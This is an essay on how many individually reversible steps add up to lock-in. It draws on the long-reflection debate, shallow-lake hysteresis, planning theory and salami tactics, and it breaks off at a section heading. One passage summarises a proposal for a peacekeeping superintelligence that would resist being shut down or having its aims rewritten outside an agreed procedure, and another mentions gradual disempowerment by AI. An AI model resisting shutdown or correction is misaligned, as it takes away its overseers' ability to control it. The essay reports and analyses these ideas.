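# Cumulative lock-in from many individually reversible steps

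## What is cumulative lock-in, and why does it trouble a body that may only veto irreversible acts?

Lock-in is an event or process after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Cumulative lock-in occurs when a sequence of steps together produces lock-in, though no single step would do so alone. Economists and ecologists have studied how small decisions add up to large unintended effects since the 1960s. The subject also matters to the philosophy of the long-term future, because it bears on whether humanity can keep its options open while it decides what to do with them.

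In the 1950s, a passenger railway line was the only transport to Ithaca, New York, that ran in all seasons and weather. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people often went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line earned too little to keep going, and the railway closed it in May 1959. The people who had been avoiding it were dismayed. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, used this example in a 1966 paper to explain "the tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* reprints the core of his argument, which is that if a hundred customers each choose x, and the market responds with one large decision X, the same hundred people would not necessarily have voted for X.

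A traveller choosing between car and train on a clear day in June compares only those two journeys. She may care a good deal about having a train in a January snowstorm, but her single fare will not settle whether there is one, so she sensibly leaves it out of the comparison. Everybody else reasons the same way, so nobody pays to keep the train available, though they value having the option, and the railway closes. Each decision to drive is easy to reverse, since the driver can return to the train the following week. Even the closure is reversible in a sense, because somebody with enough money could restore the service.

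The environmental scientist William Odum applied the idea to land and water in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970, people destroyed almost half the coastal marshland of Connecticut and Massachusetts by converting hundreds of small tracts one at a time, though nobody had planned a loss on that scale. Drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami, added one by one, damaged the Florida Everglades in the same way, and Odum could not see how anyone would now reverse the "decision" to degrade them.

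### The long reflection and the appeal of a veto

A railway and a marsh are local losses, but the same pattern causes trouble on a much larger scale for the long reflection. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed this as a period in which humanity avoids irreversible acts while it works out what is of value. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), it follows what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction, or of some equally permanent disaster, is low and stays low. At that point, Ord writes in a passage quoted in the 2026 essay *For A Deep Reflection*, "we will have room to breathe", and people can consider at leisure which future they want before they try to build it across the galaxy. The standard reason for waiting, which the essay gives, is that people who had settled space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and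 people today have no special reason to think themselves the first generation free of serious moral error.

Ord asks humanity to have enough confidence in the broad shape of its goal before each "bold and potentially irreversible action", by which he means any action that could plausibly lock in substantial parts of the future. Humanity need not finish moral philosophy first. He suggests preserving options as a guiding principle, but notes that some options, such as deliberate extinction, are bad to keep because using them would destroy most of the others. For these he suggests delaying humanity's ability to choose the option, or requiring a large supermajority, as constitutions often do.

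Ord's test applies to one action at a time. That suits the launch of a fleet of starships, but in Ithaca there would have been no bold action to test until the railway announced the closure.

The length of the period matters a great deal here, and advocates have named very different ones. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) quotes "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, thousands or millions from the writer Wei Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. Little else about the plan was settled. *Quotes about the long reflection* reports that very few public sources on the idea could be found on the day Ord's book came out.

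Suppose, purely for illustration, that ordinary social change permanently closes off one per cent of humanity's remaining options every decade. About 90 per cent would be left after a century, 37 per cent after a thousand years, and four thousandths of one per cent after ten thousand years. This isn't a forecast, because real options also reappear and new ones arise, but it shows that a loss too small to notice within a lifetime could defeat the purpose of a reflection that lasts for the longer of these periods. A faster reflection would partly avoid this problem, and *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that AI-assisted thinking will achieve more in a few years than unaided people could in a thousand. That would help if only the thinking sped up. If the same AI also speeds up commerce, politics and the rest of social life, more steps will fit into each year, and cumulative change depends on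 the number of steps.

Somebody would presumably have to stop people from taking irreversible steps in the meantime. The most modest candidate is a body with a veto-only mandate, which could forbid irreversible acts but not order, initiate or restore anything. Ord has not proposed one. Replying to Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he is wary of giving the reflection any formal structure because he thinks this could raise the chance of getting stuck in a trap. Still, a body with such limited powers understandably appeals to people who want the reflection to happen.

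A body that may only veto irreversible acts decides very little. It needs no theory of what a good future looks like, only a way to recognise irreversible acts, so the people who disagree most about values could all live under it while they argue. It can also safely err on the side of caution, because it can later lift a ban on something harmless but cannot undo a terrible, irreversible act that it allowed. It needs less power than a government does, and rival states that would never accept a common ruler might accept a body that can only veto a short list of things. Because it cannot initiate anything, it is also a less attractive target for capture.

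The Ithaca case shows a weakness, though. If a veto-only body had forbidden the closure, the line would still not have covered its costs. Somebody would have had to pay for the trains, and such a body has no power to make anyone pay.

### The night watchman

The closest thing to a worked-out design is a 2025 proposal by an AI alignment researcher, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. The name comes from the "night-watchman state", an idea popularised by the political philosopher Robert Nozick. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does nothing else. The proposal applies this idea to world politics. It assumes that people have learned to build AI systems they can trust, and that the great powers are racing toward superintelligence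 in a way that could end in war. The powers then agree to build one system to keep the peace.

Its central duties are to stop countries from invading one another, to stop genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that it has not checked. Ordinary police would still handle one-off murders. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. It would watch the world only as closely as these duties require. It would also block extortion in negotiations between states, and it would resist attempts to shut it down or rewrite its aims, except through a procedure its makers had agreed on in advance.

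The paper comes closest to a veto on irreversible acts in its treatment of space. It gives the example of England signing a treaty in 1700 that hands Canada to the other great powers in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today would honour the treaty, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for future people and had no idea what they were giving away. In the paper's view, if a country bought up a large part of the reachable universe now, that deal should not be honoured either, and the night watchman should stop any probes the country sent to settle its purchase. A veto suits this case well because the launch is a single visible event and it is known who is responsible. The launch is also about as irreversible as anything can be, since a fast enough probe eventually passes beyond the reach of anything sent after it.

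The proposal says little about any other kind of lock-in. It says that people should be "pretty scared of permanent lock-in" early in the transition to superintelligence, and names entrenched AI-enforced authoritarianism as one type. It does not say how the watchman would recognise lock-in that arrives without a coup or a launch. One reader noticed this gap and listed gradual disempowerment among the catastrophes that could still happen under the watchman's protection. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over the work for which firms and governments used to need them. No step in that process is an invasion or a bioweapon. The same reader thought that enforced peace might make the problem easier, because states under less military threat would feel less pressure to compete economically. That seems right, but enforced peace would only slow the process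 and would not make anyone responsible for stopping it.

The watchman has much more power than a veto-only body would. It may earn resources in the world economy and improve itself, and it can disarm an army. So the reader's worry applies more strongly to the veto-only body.

The author's intuition is that the watchman's role is too limited to cause lock-in itself, since it does not decide how to allocate the universe, but the author admits that certain wordings of the role could. If the founding document named the United States and China, for instance, it might keep them important long after they would otherwise have ceased to matter, as if an old treaty still gave the Vatican great power. Changing the watchman's duties, or retiring it, would take a consensus of the major powers, which protects it from capture but also gives each of them a veto over ending the arrangement. Another reader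 pointed out that states bargain today knowing that war is the last resort. Once the watchman rules war out, whatever replaces it as the last resort will shape every later deal, including the deal about how to move on from the watchman.

### What it takes for a feature of society to be locked in

This report has so far used "lock-in" loosely, but the standard definition is more precise, and the difference affects the argument. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) examine whether artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human mental work, could make institutions that last for millions of years. They treat lock-in as a change in what an observer could reasonably expect. A feature of the world, such as a form of government or the values of powerful people, is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and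 is significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. A great deal can be locked in even if the feature keeps changing, as in a society bound to alternate forever between two constitutions.

MacAskill adopts this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He explains that the more obvious definition, a state that society cannot leave, would exclude some of the cases that worry him most. In these cases, a ruling group shapes society in a certain way and goes on doing so indefinitely. Its members could change their minds and alter the whole arrangement at any time, but they never will. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, this is lock-in because an observer can now predict the outcome.

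Either irreversibility or lock-in can therefore occur without much of the other. Many changes are irreversible but lock in very little. Nobody can bring back the Ithaca of 1955, yet knowing that its railway closed barely helps an observer predict the year 3000. The ruling group that could reform but won't has locked in a great deal, perhaps without taking a single irreversible step. A body whose mandate covers only irreversible acts has no grounds to act against that group.

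MacAskill points out that the definition also has no bright line between "notable" uncertainty and lesser uncertainty, or between a "significant" reduction and a small one. This hardly matters for a single dramatic event, but it matters a lot for a sequence of minor decisions. Suppose twenty forms of world government are all still possible, and each decision leaves one of them with no realistic chance. Going from twenty to nineteen is not a significant reduction, and neither is going from nineteen to eighteen. But after eighteen such decisions only two forms are left and the world has plainly undergone lock-in, even though an observer who checked each decision against the definition would have found that none of them qualified.

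MacAskill describes one way such a series could sustain itself, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders of a world government secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure another forty. Each extension looks temporary when they make it because it has an end date, but the series of extensions never ends. He concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. This example is more sinister than the Ithaca one because somebody is directing the process, but a body that looked only for irreversible acts would have the same difficulty with both, because it would find only reversible steps, such as the first ten-year arrangement.

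### Hanson's objection, and the quarrel over "irreversible"

Hanson made the most direct attack on the long reflection, and it starts from ordinary social change. He observes that small local choices are correlated across people and over time, because people copy one another and respond to the same prices and fashions. The choices therefore add up instead of cancelling out. Within a few decades they produce changes so broad that society would find them extremely hard to undo, even where undoing them is possible in principle. He considers this normal for human societies. Preventing it for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which are few and local by comparison. He thinks such coordination could fairly be called world government.

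Hanson also argues that people living through the pause would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and that many would come to think it right and even ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could block the end, and the reflection might go on for ever. Kahn's travellers still wanted their train after it had gone, but Hanson's point is that people can lose the wish to go back along with the means. A regime for keeping options open could do this to them as thoroughly as anything it was set up to prevent. Some readers attribute his hostility to unusual values, since he has written at length, and without much alarm, about a future economy run by copies of human minds. Hanson answered that he does have values, that such a world contains a great deal of what he cares about, and that he would prefer it to an eternal reflection. His claim about correlated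 choices does not depend on that preference.

Some object that a static world is unnatural, but history suggests that people can live without rapid change. As far as archaeologists can tell, human tools hardly changed for tens of thousands of years at a stretch. Those societies were static because they had no way to change quickly, however. A long reflection would have to restrain people who could, and that takes enforcement.

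Ord replies that Hanson attacked a straw man. In his comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They meant to delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. This answers the objection that the reflection would freeze the world, but ordinary changes would continue, and Hanson's concern was that those would add up. Ord expects the traps to move slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai is less hopeful, and suspects that human flaws could send the process off course early on, toward a wrong destination from which it would not recover. Neither offers much evidence, but their disagreement matters because a modest guardian may be enough if people can see slow traps coming. Ithaca and the Everglades suggest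 that people can watch a slow loss for years, regret it, and still carry on.

When Hanson's post first circulated, one reader defended the long reflection by narrowing what it would forbid. The reader thought that much of Hanson's argument depended on the words "in principle", and proposed that the reflection permit very many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as a core of truth-seeking stayed in charge of the long-term direction. It would forbid only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson replied that reversibility depends on the cost and coordination that reversal would take, and that if these are allowed to be large enough, it is not clear that any choice is ever irreversible, "besides total extinction".

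That goes slightly too far, since the probe that has passed beyond reach is a second exception, and there may be a few more. But the exchange shows a problem for a veto-only body. If it adopts the reader's strict standard, it can forbid very few acts. It can then leave ordinary life alone, which was the attraction, but it must also allow every step of the Ithaca kind. If it instead counts an act as irreversible whenever returning to an earlier state would take a lot of time, resources and agreement, then a few decades of normal social change will qualify. The body would have to supervise that change, which would bring it close to the world government that Hanson warned about.

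A compromise threshold between the two would still let small acts add up to a change that is hard to reverse. Suppose the body forbids any act that would take more than a hundred units of effort to undo, and people then take five hundred acts that would each take one unit. The body forbids none of them, yet undoing them all would take at least five hundred units, and more if the later acts have made the earlier ones harder to undo. If the body instead measured the effort needed to return to a fixed starting point, it would stop the hundred-and-first act. It would then have to explain to the person responsible why her act counts as irreversible when the hundred before it, which were just as small and as easily undone, did not.

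## If every step can be undone, how can the whole be impossible to undo?

There is a short argument that if every step can be undone, the whole can be too. Suppose a society takes forty steps, moving from state S0 through S1, S2 and so on to S40, and that from each state people can get back to the one before it. Then they can return from S40 to S39, from S39 to S38, and so on down to S0. The same reasoning works for any number of steps.

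Computer scientists use this fact in automated planning, the study of how to find sequences of actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021) observe in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* that reversible actions cannot lead to a dead end, so a program that takes only reversible actions can act safely without first identifying every danger.

If a society cannot get back to S0, it must therefore have taken at least one step that it could not undo. The step it took from the last state where S0 was still within reach must have been irreversible, since otherwise people could undo it and then carry on back to S0. This seems to help a body that may only veto irreversible acts, since it would only have to find that step and forbid it.

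The argument is valid, so whenever a series of apparently reversible steps turns out to be irreversible, one of its assumptions has failed. It assumes that people can undo each step from the situation they are actually in, and that taking back an act restores the earlier state. It treats a return as either possible or impossible, with nothing in between. It also assumes that the ability to return doesn't lapse with time, that nobody else has to agree, and that people still want to go back. In practice all six can fail. (Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state, if only because everyone has grown older, so "state" here has to mean the features of the world that people care about restoring.)

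### Steps that depend on one another

Suppose a country trains its midwives at three schools, in the capital, at the port and in the hills. To reopen a closed school, the health ministry needs experienced teachers, whom it can borrow from a school that is still open. The ministry closes the hill school to save money, knowing that it could use teachers from either of the other two to reopen it. Some years later it closes the port school, which it could still reopen with teachers from the capital. Then it closes the school in the capital. Once those teachers have retired or found other work, nobody is left to train midwives or new teachers.

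The three closures are separately reversible, which means that the ministry could undo any one of them if it had not made the others. But the closure in the capital is not reversible in context, which means that the ministry cannot undo it given the closures it had already made. This is only because the capital's school closed last. If the ministry had closed it first, teachers from the port could have reopened it. A foreign country might lend some teachers even now, which would make the closure very expensive to reverse rather than impossible, but the cost of reversal would still have jumped at the last step.

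Chrpa and colleagues give a simpler example with a truck. One-way roads lead from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, so a driver who has gone from A to B can return through C. But if a truck may enter a place only when no other truck is there, the driver's return depends on whether another truck is at C, even though the trip from A to B does not pass through C. Checking only A and B before approving the trip would miss this problem.

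They also prove that, under mild conditions, one fixed recipe will undo an action from every possible state only if it involves nothing beyond the features of the world that the action itself depends on. Loading a parcel onto a truck passes, because unloading it involves only the parcel, the truck and the place where it stands. Closing a school fails, because the recipe for reopening it draws on the other schools. Few public decisions would probably pass, since undoing them usually takes money, staff or votes that other decisions also use up.

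If an action fails the test, somebody has to check it against the current state of everything else that its reversal might need. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) shows that deciding whether an action is reversible is in general at least as hard as planning, so there is almost certainly no quick method that works in every case. A guardian of reversibility would therefore need a good working knowledge of its society, even though it had no opinion about how that society should develop.

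### Thresholds and the shallow lake

The ministry could see that it was closing its last school, but with a shallow lake, the decisive step can look exactly like the ones before it.

Farms and sewage works release phosphorus into lakes, where it feeds algae. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, explains why a shallow lake may stay clear for a long time as phosphorus builds up and then abruptly turn murky. In a clear lake, plants on the bottom hold the mud in place, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. In a murky lake, the plants get too little light to grow. Without them, waves and fish stir up the mud, making the water murkier, and the tiny animals have nowhere to hide from the fish that eat them. Both conditions therefore sustain themselves. This produces hysteresis, meaning that the phosphorus level at which the lake changes depends on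 whether phosphorus is rising or falling.

Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, use a standard model of this process that fits on one line:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(x² + 1)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the algae, a is the amount flowing into the lake, and b is the rate at which the lake loses it. The last term represents phosphorus that the lake recycles, mostly from the mud. It is tiny when x is small, rises steeply in the middle range and then levels off. All quantities are in scaled units. If b is 0.6, a clear lake stays clear until the inflow reaches 0.1021. Then x climbs from about 0.4 to about 1, and the lake turns green. To get clear water back, people must reduce the inflow well below that level, to 0.0898.

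Suppose that each farm around the lake adds 0.001 to the inflow. With 102 farms the lake is still clear, but the 103rd turns it green. If that farm then shuts down, the water stays green, even though it was clear with 102 farms before. It clears only after fourteen farms have shut down. The retracing argument fails here because closing the farm reverses the act without restoring the lake's earlier state. Closing it would have worked if done quickly, before much phosphorus had built up, but by the time the lake is visibly green it is too late.

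Whether the lake can recover depends on the parameter b. If b is above about 0.65, the lake has no hysteresis and follows the inflow up and down. If b is 0.5 or less, the lake stays green even when the inflow stops completely, and people can restore it only by changing the lake itself, for instance by introducing different fish. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021), a survey, classifies lakes as reversible, hysteretic or irreversible on this basis. Estimates of the parameters vary widely between lakes, so people who live beside a lake may not know which kind it is.

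Even good management can leave the lake close to the threshold. When Mäler and colleagues balance the value of farming against that of clean water, with a fairly high weight on the water, the best inflow is 0.1, only about 2 per cent below the point at which the lake turns green. If two communities share the lake and each considers only its own interests, the inflow may settle at 0.1012, which is closer still, or at 0.2108, with the lake already green. If the lake is green when the communities agree to cooperate, they must cut the inflow to 0.0898 and wait for the water to clear before raising the inflow to 0.1. Observation is of limited help, because people learn fastest about the threshold when the lake is already close to it, as Singh, Quinn and colleagues (2018) found with a similar model in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*.

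Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands seems to have behaved much as the model predicts. In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues followed the lake for more than thirty years. Its underwater plants vanished in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979 the Dutch cut the phosphorus inflow from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. The algae soon declined, but the water stayed murky, largely because wind and bottom-feeding fish kept stirring up the mud. Plants returned only once phosphorus had fallen below 0.10, less than half the level at which they had disappeared. The whole lake was clear again from 1996, seventeen years after the cut, and by then commercial fishermen had removed much of the bream. The researchers caution that field data alone cannot prove causation.

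It is far from settled how common this is. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If lakes had two alternative states, averaging each lake's data over several years should have separated them into two clusters. Instead the lakes fell closer to a single line, and with five-year averages nutrients explained over 80 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll, a measure of algae. Lake Veluwe doesn't quite contradict this, since its algae also declined as phosphorus fell, while the water's clarity and the plants took longer to recover. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a review of tipping points across several sciences, still ranks shallow lakes among the best-documented candidates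 for alternative states, but reports the disagreement too. So hysteresis is worth guarding against, but it would be a mistake to assume that every slow change has a hidden threshold.

### Costs that add and chances that multiply

Returning to the start can also become infeasible even when there is no threshold and no step depends on another. Undoing each step usually takes some effort and carries some risk of failure, and both add up.

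Suppose people have taken a hundred steps, and each reversal has a 99 per cent chance of success. Each step seems reversible on its own, but if the chances are independent, all hundred reversals succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of undoing every step, each reversal would have to succeed 99.95 per cent of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, however. If the reversals would either all succeed or all fail together, the overall chance is still 99 per cent, so it matters whether the risks have a common source.

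When a reversal fails, people can often try again, but then the total cost has no upper limit. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, distinguish actions that can possibly be undone from actions that can certainly be undone, and ask how much undoing them could cost in the worst case. They tested 1,871 actions from a standard collection of planning problems, using a restricted search that left many unclassified. For 900 actions they found a possible way back. For 383 of these they could guarantee a return at a limited cost. For another 506 they could guarantee an eventual return, but only through repeated attempts with no limit on the total cost. Nearly all of those 506 came from a single problem, so the proportions mean little outside the test. Still, these cases show that somebody can truthfully promise to reverse a decision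 without knowing what the reversal will cost.

Reversal costs add up, as in the example of the five hundred small acts. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, defines the reversibility of a decision as one divided by the direct cost of reversing it. If forty steps each cost one unit to undo, the reversibility of the whole sequence is one fortieth.

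Failed attempts at reversal can also make later attempts harder. Abbas (2026), in *Energy-fed commitment*, models a physical structure that has settled into one of two states and stiffens each time it recovers from a disturbance. In one set of simulations, the first push reversed the structure about 28 per cent of the time, and the ninth about once in 8,000. Abbas assumes the stiffening rather than deriving it, so the model is not evidence about societies. One political equivalent would be a government that survives a challenge and then rewrites the rules to make the next one less likely to succeed.

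Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, offer a way to combine cost and chance in one number. They worked at DeepMind, an AI company, and wanted to stop AI agents from doing needless damage on the way to a goal, for example by breaking a vase that stands in the shortest path across a room. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

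R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of moves needed to get from x to y, and γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that sets how heavily delay counts. E stands for the expected value, which averages over anything left to chance, and "max" means that the formula uses whichever plan gives the highest average. A plan that never arrives scores zero.

Suppose that γ is 0.99, that undoing each step takes five moves, and that every move is sure to work. After one step, the start has a reachability of 0.99^5, or 0.95. After ten steps, the way back takes fifty moves and reachability is 0.61. After forty steps, it takes two hundred moves and reachability is 0.13. If each of the forty reversals also has a 1 per cent chance of failing permanently, reachability falls to 0.09. But if γ is 1 and every move is sure to work, reachability stays at 1, because the formula then measures only whether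 a return is possible. The retracing argument uses the same standard, under which the forty steps make the start no less reachable.

The score has weaknesses. It depends heavily on γ, and if γ were 0.999, the same forty steps would still score 0.82. It also gives about 0.5 both to a certain return that takes 69 moves and to an immediate return that depends on a coin toss, though these are very different situations. The drops in the score also get smaller as the steps accumulate, from about 0.05 for the first step to less than 0.01 for the fortieth, so someone who looked only at the size of each drop would become less worried over time.

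Krakovna and colleagues also point out that once an agent has done anything irreversible, the reachability of the exact starting state is zero, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. They therefore prefer to average the loss of reachability over all possible states, relative to a baseline, though choosing that baseline raises its own difficulties. For cumulative lock-in, this average is closer to what people care about, since they want to keep many futures open and not just be able to return to one past state.

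### Waiting, permission and the wish to go back

The cost of reversing a step can also change without anyone taking another step. Canonaco and colleagues give the example of an online order. Before the seller ships it, the buyer can cancel, search again and put the item back in the cart at a total cost of 3. After it has shipped, getting back to the same point costs 12, even though the buyer has done nothing in the meantime, because sending back the parcel alone costs 10.

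Suppose a government takes one step a year and can easily undo each one for five years. Each step is reversible when the government takes it, both on its own and in context. After forty years, though, the government can no longer easily undo thirty-five of them. The retracing argument requires every reversal to be available when people start to go back, and checking each step on the day it is decided cannot establish that. A veto would be unlikely to help, because the loss happens when a deadline passes rather than when someone acts.

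Moving too fast can be as harmful as waiting too long. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018) models a lake that receives phosphorus in separate pulses and partly recovers between them. Whether the lake stays clear depends on both the size and the frequency of the pulses. A lake that would recover from any one pulse, given time, can still turn green if the next one comes too soon.

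Other people can also make it hard to go back. Suppose a town sells its park to forty buyers, one plot at a time. The town could probably buy back any one plot at a fair price, but it needs all forty to restore the park, and an owner who realises this can hold out for far more than her plot is worth. Kahn's rail travellers had a related problem, since each could go back to taking the train but could not bring back enough other passengers to pay for the service.

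Krueger and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which white residents left many neighbourhoods in American cities between the 1940s and the 1970s once the share of Black residents passed a certain level. Those neighbourhoods rarely changed back. In simple models this can happen even if everyone would prefer to live in a mixed area. A family that left could move back, but that alone would not restore the old mix of neighbours. Critics point out that these models ignore racist housing policy and differences in wealth, which also determined who could live where. That criticism seems right, and both make reversal harder still, because people who wanted to undo the change would have to change laws and lending practices as well as persuade their neighbours.

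Finally, people may stop wanting to return. The reachability formula does not account for this, because it assumes that somebody will follow the best plan for going back. Suppose people could return in five moves, but there is only a 10% chance that they will ever choose to. The reachability is 0.95, but the probability that they return is 0.1.

Imagine a village school that teaches in a minority language and switches one subject a year to the national language. The school could undo any of these changes the following September. After a generation, it still has the old textbooks and several teachers who could use them, but the parents learned most subjects in the national language and see no reason for their children to do otherwise.

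This kind of change is less clearly a loss. Hardly anyone wants to bring back slavery, and a long reflection would be pointless if it never changed what people want. Whether the change is a loss seems to depend on how the wish disappeared. People who gave up an option after thinking hard about it are in a better position than people who never learned what it was like.

An option also stays open only if people decline to give it up every time they have the chance. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* applies this to social movements. If a movement has repeated chances to take a step that is hard to reverse, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum above zero, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. At a probability of 1 per cent a year, the chance of taking it within a century is 63 per cent.

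### Where the irreversible step lies

If a society strictly cannot return to where it began, and its options did not lapse while it waited, then by the retracing argument it must have taken a step that was irreversible in context. With joint dependence, that step is noticeable, at least to someone keeping track of the other schools. There is also such a step at a hidden threshold, but the people who approve the 103rd farm may be unable to tell it apart from the 102nd.

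In graded erosion, no step makes a return impossible. Each step reduces the return's score by the same proportion. A limit of 0.5 on the score would forbid the fourteenth step and a limit of 0.6 the eleventh, but each of these steps is the same as the one before it, as was the hundred-and-first small act.

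## How does gradual capture of resources become permanent?

When no step in a series looks worse than the one before it, someone can deliberately pursue a large gain in pieces too small to provoke resistance. This is called salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand without starting major wars, traces the phrase to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi. He claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "like slices of salami".

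Capture can also happen without such a plan, when one party grows faster than the others. Either way, for a long time the others could take back any single gain. The capture becomes permanent when they lose that ability.

### Slices too small to fight over

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling thinks a child must have invented the tactic. When his parents tell him to stay out of the water, he sits on the bank with his feet in it, reasoning that he isn't really "in". Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades at the same depth, then slightly deeper, and soon his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

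Parents who tell a child to stay out of the water may mean it, but they won't take the child home for wet feet, and the child knows it. Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argues that most commitments between states have the same weakness. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so its threat doesn't deter intrusions below some level, and usually nobody can say where that level is. A rival can test for it at little risk by flying a plane over the border and calling the flight a mistake if the defender objects. If the defender does nothing, the rival sends another plane and now has a precedent.

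A threat to fight over every small encroachment is hard to believe, because fighting would harm the defender far more than the encroachment would. A threat to fight only over large encroachments is easier to believe, but it effectively permits small ones. Schelling suggests overreacting now and then, so that no intruder can be sure a small encroachment is safe. He compares this to setting an occasional booby trap at random when reliable trip-wires are not available. This may well work for a great power, but a body that has to justify its vetoes could hardly adopt it, since it would have to forbid some harmless acts without being able to give a reason.

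Salami tactics also change who has to start the fight. Before a seizure, the aggressor must cross a defended line, but afterwards the defender must attack to get the land back. In the formal model in *Salami Tactics*, a seizure is most tempting when it is easy to carry out and hard to reverse, when retaliating would do the defender serious harm, and when the defender has little fear of further seizures but the aggressor expects to make some. An aggressor can help create these conditions. It has reason to build on the land it has taken, so that nobody can easily restore the old border, and to insist that this demand is its last.

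### Why a defender who sees the whole plan may still concede

In the model that the political scientist James Fearon (1996) sets out in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, the defender concedes without the inattention that the parents at the waterside could blame. Both sides know everything, including where the sequence will end.

Two states share a territory. In each period the first state, the aggressor, announces a new division, and the second, the defender, either accepts it or goes to war. War is costly and leaves one state with all the territory. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so whatever the defender gives up now will weaken it later. The aggressor cannot make a binding promise to stop.

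In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the defender is neutral about risk. The aggressor's best demand is then

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + c(1 − δ)²

where x is the aggressor's share and c is what a war would cost the defender, in units of the value of holding the whole territory for one period. The symbol δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each state values the next period compared with this one. Suppose c is 1 and δ is 0.9. Each slice is then 1 per cent of the territory. A defender that starts with half holds a quarter after twenty-five periods, and eventually has nothing. It never fights, because the aggressor always asks for just little enough to make accepting as good as fighting.

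Knowing that lost territory will weaken it makes the defender resist more, which makes each loss smaller and harder to notice but doesn't change where the losses lead. If territory had no effect on military strength, the aggressor would take 10 per cent immediately and could never get any more. Because territory does affect strength, the defender refuses to give up so much at once, and the aggressor demands only 1 per cent each period. After ten periods the defender has lost as much as it would have in the other case, with more losses to follow. If both states were more patient, with δ at 0.99, each loss would be only a hundredth of 1 per cent, and the defender would take 2,500 periods to go from a half to a quarter of the territory.

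If the aggressor could bind itself to take 10 per cent once and then stop, the defender would keep 40 per cent for ever instead of ending with nothing. Yet with a discount factor δ of 0.9, the defender values the two outcomes equally at the start, because it gives so little weight to the distant periods in which it has almost nothing left. People living in those periods would presumably disagree, so a binding promise may matter far more to them than to the government that has to negotiate it.

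In the model, whether one state eliminates the other depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. If a little extra territory improves the odds a great deal, which Fearon calls offence dominance, a state that starts well ahead gradually absorbs all or nearly all of the other. Even the state that makes the demands can be absorbed this way, making concessions to avoid a war. If extra territory improves the odds only slightly, which he calls defence dominance, almost any starting point leads to a stable and roughly equal division, because a small state stays dangerous and the large one has to make concessions to it. Fearon proves that much the same pattern holds under nearly any bargaining procedure in which both sides can always choose war, provided each would rather fight than accept some of the possible divisions.

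Concessions keep the peace only while the aggressor can make each demand as small as it likes and the odds of winning a war shift smoothly. An island that two states cannot share may be too large to concede. Control of a river or a commanding height, such as the Golan Heights, may shift the odds abruptly. Both sides would be better off if the aggressor could commit to not using that advantage, but the defender has no reason to believe such a promise and may choose to fight at once. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and the crisis over Czechoslovakia that led to the Munich agreement. If no conspicuous threshold provokes resistance, the defender may keep conceding until it is eliminated without a fight.

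Fearon also suspects that the slicing would stop if every change in the division needed both sides' agreement, at least where neither would rather fight than keep what it has, because the losing side could veto each slice. But an aggressor who uses salami tactics takes the slice first, without seeking agreement, and leaves the defender to respond.

### Small land grabs since 1918

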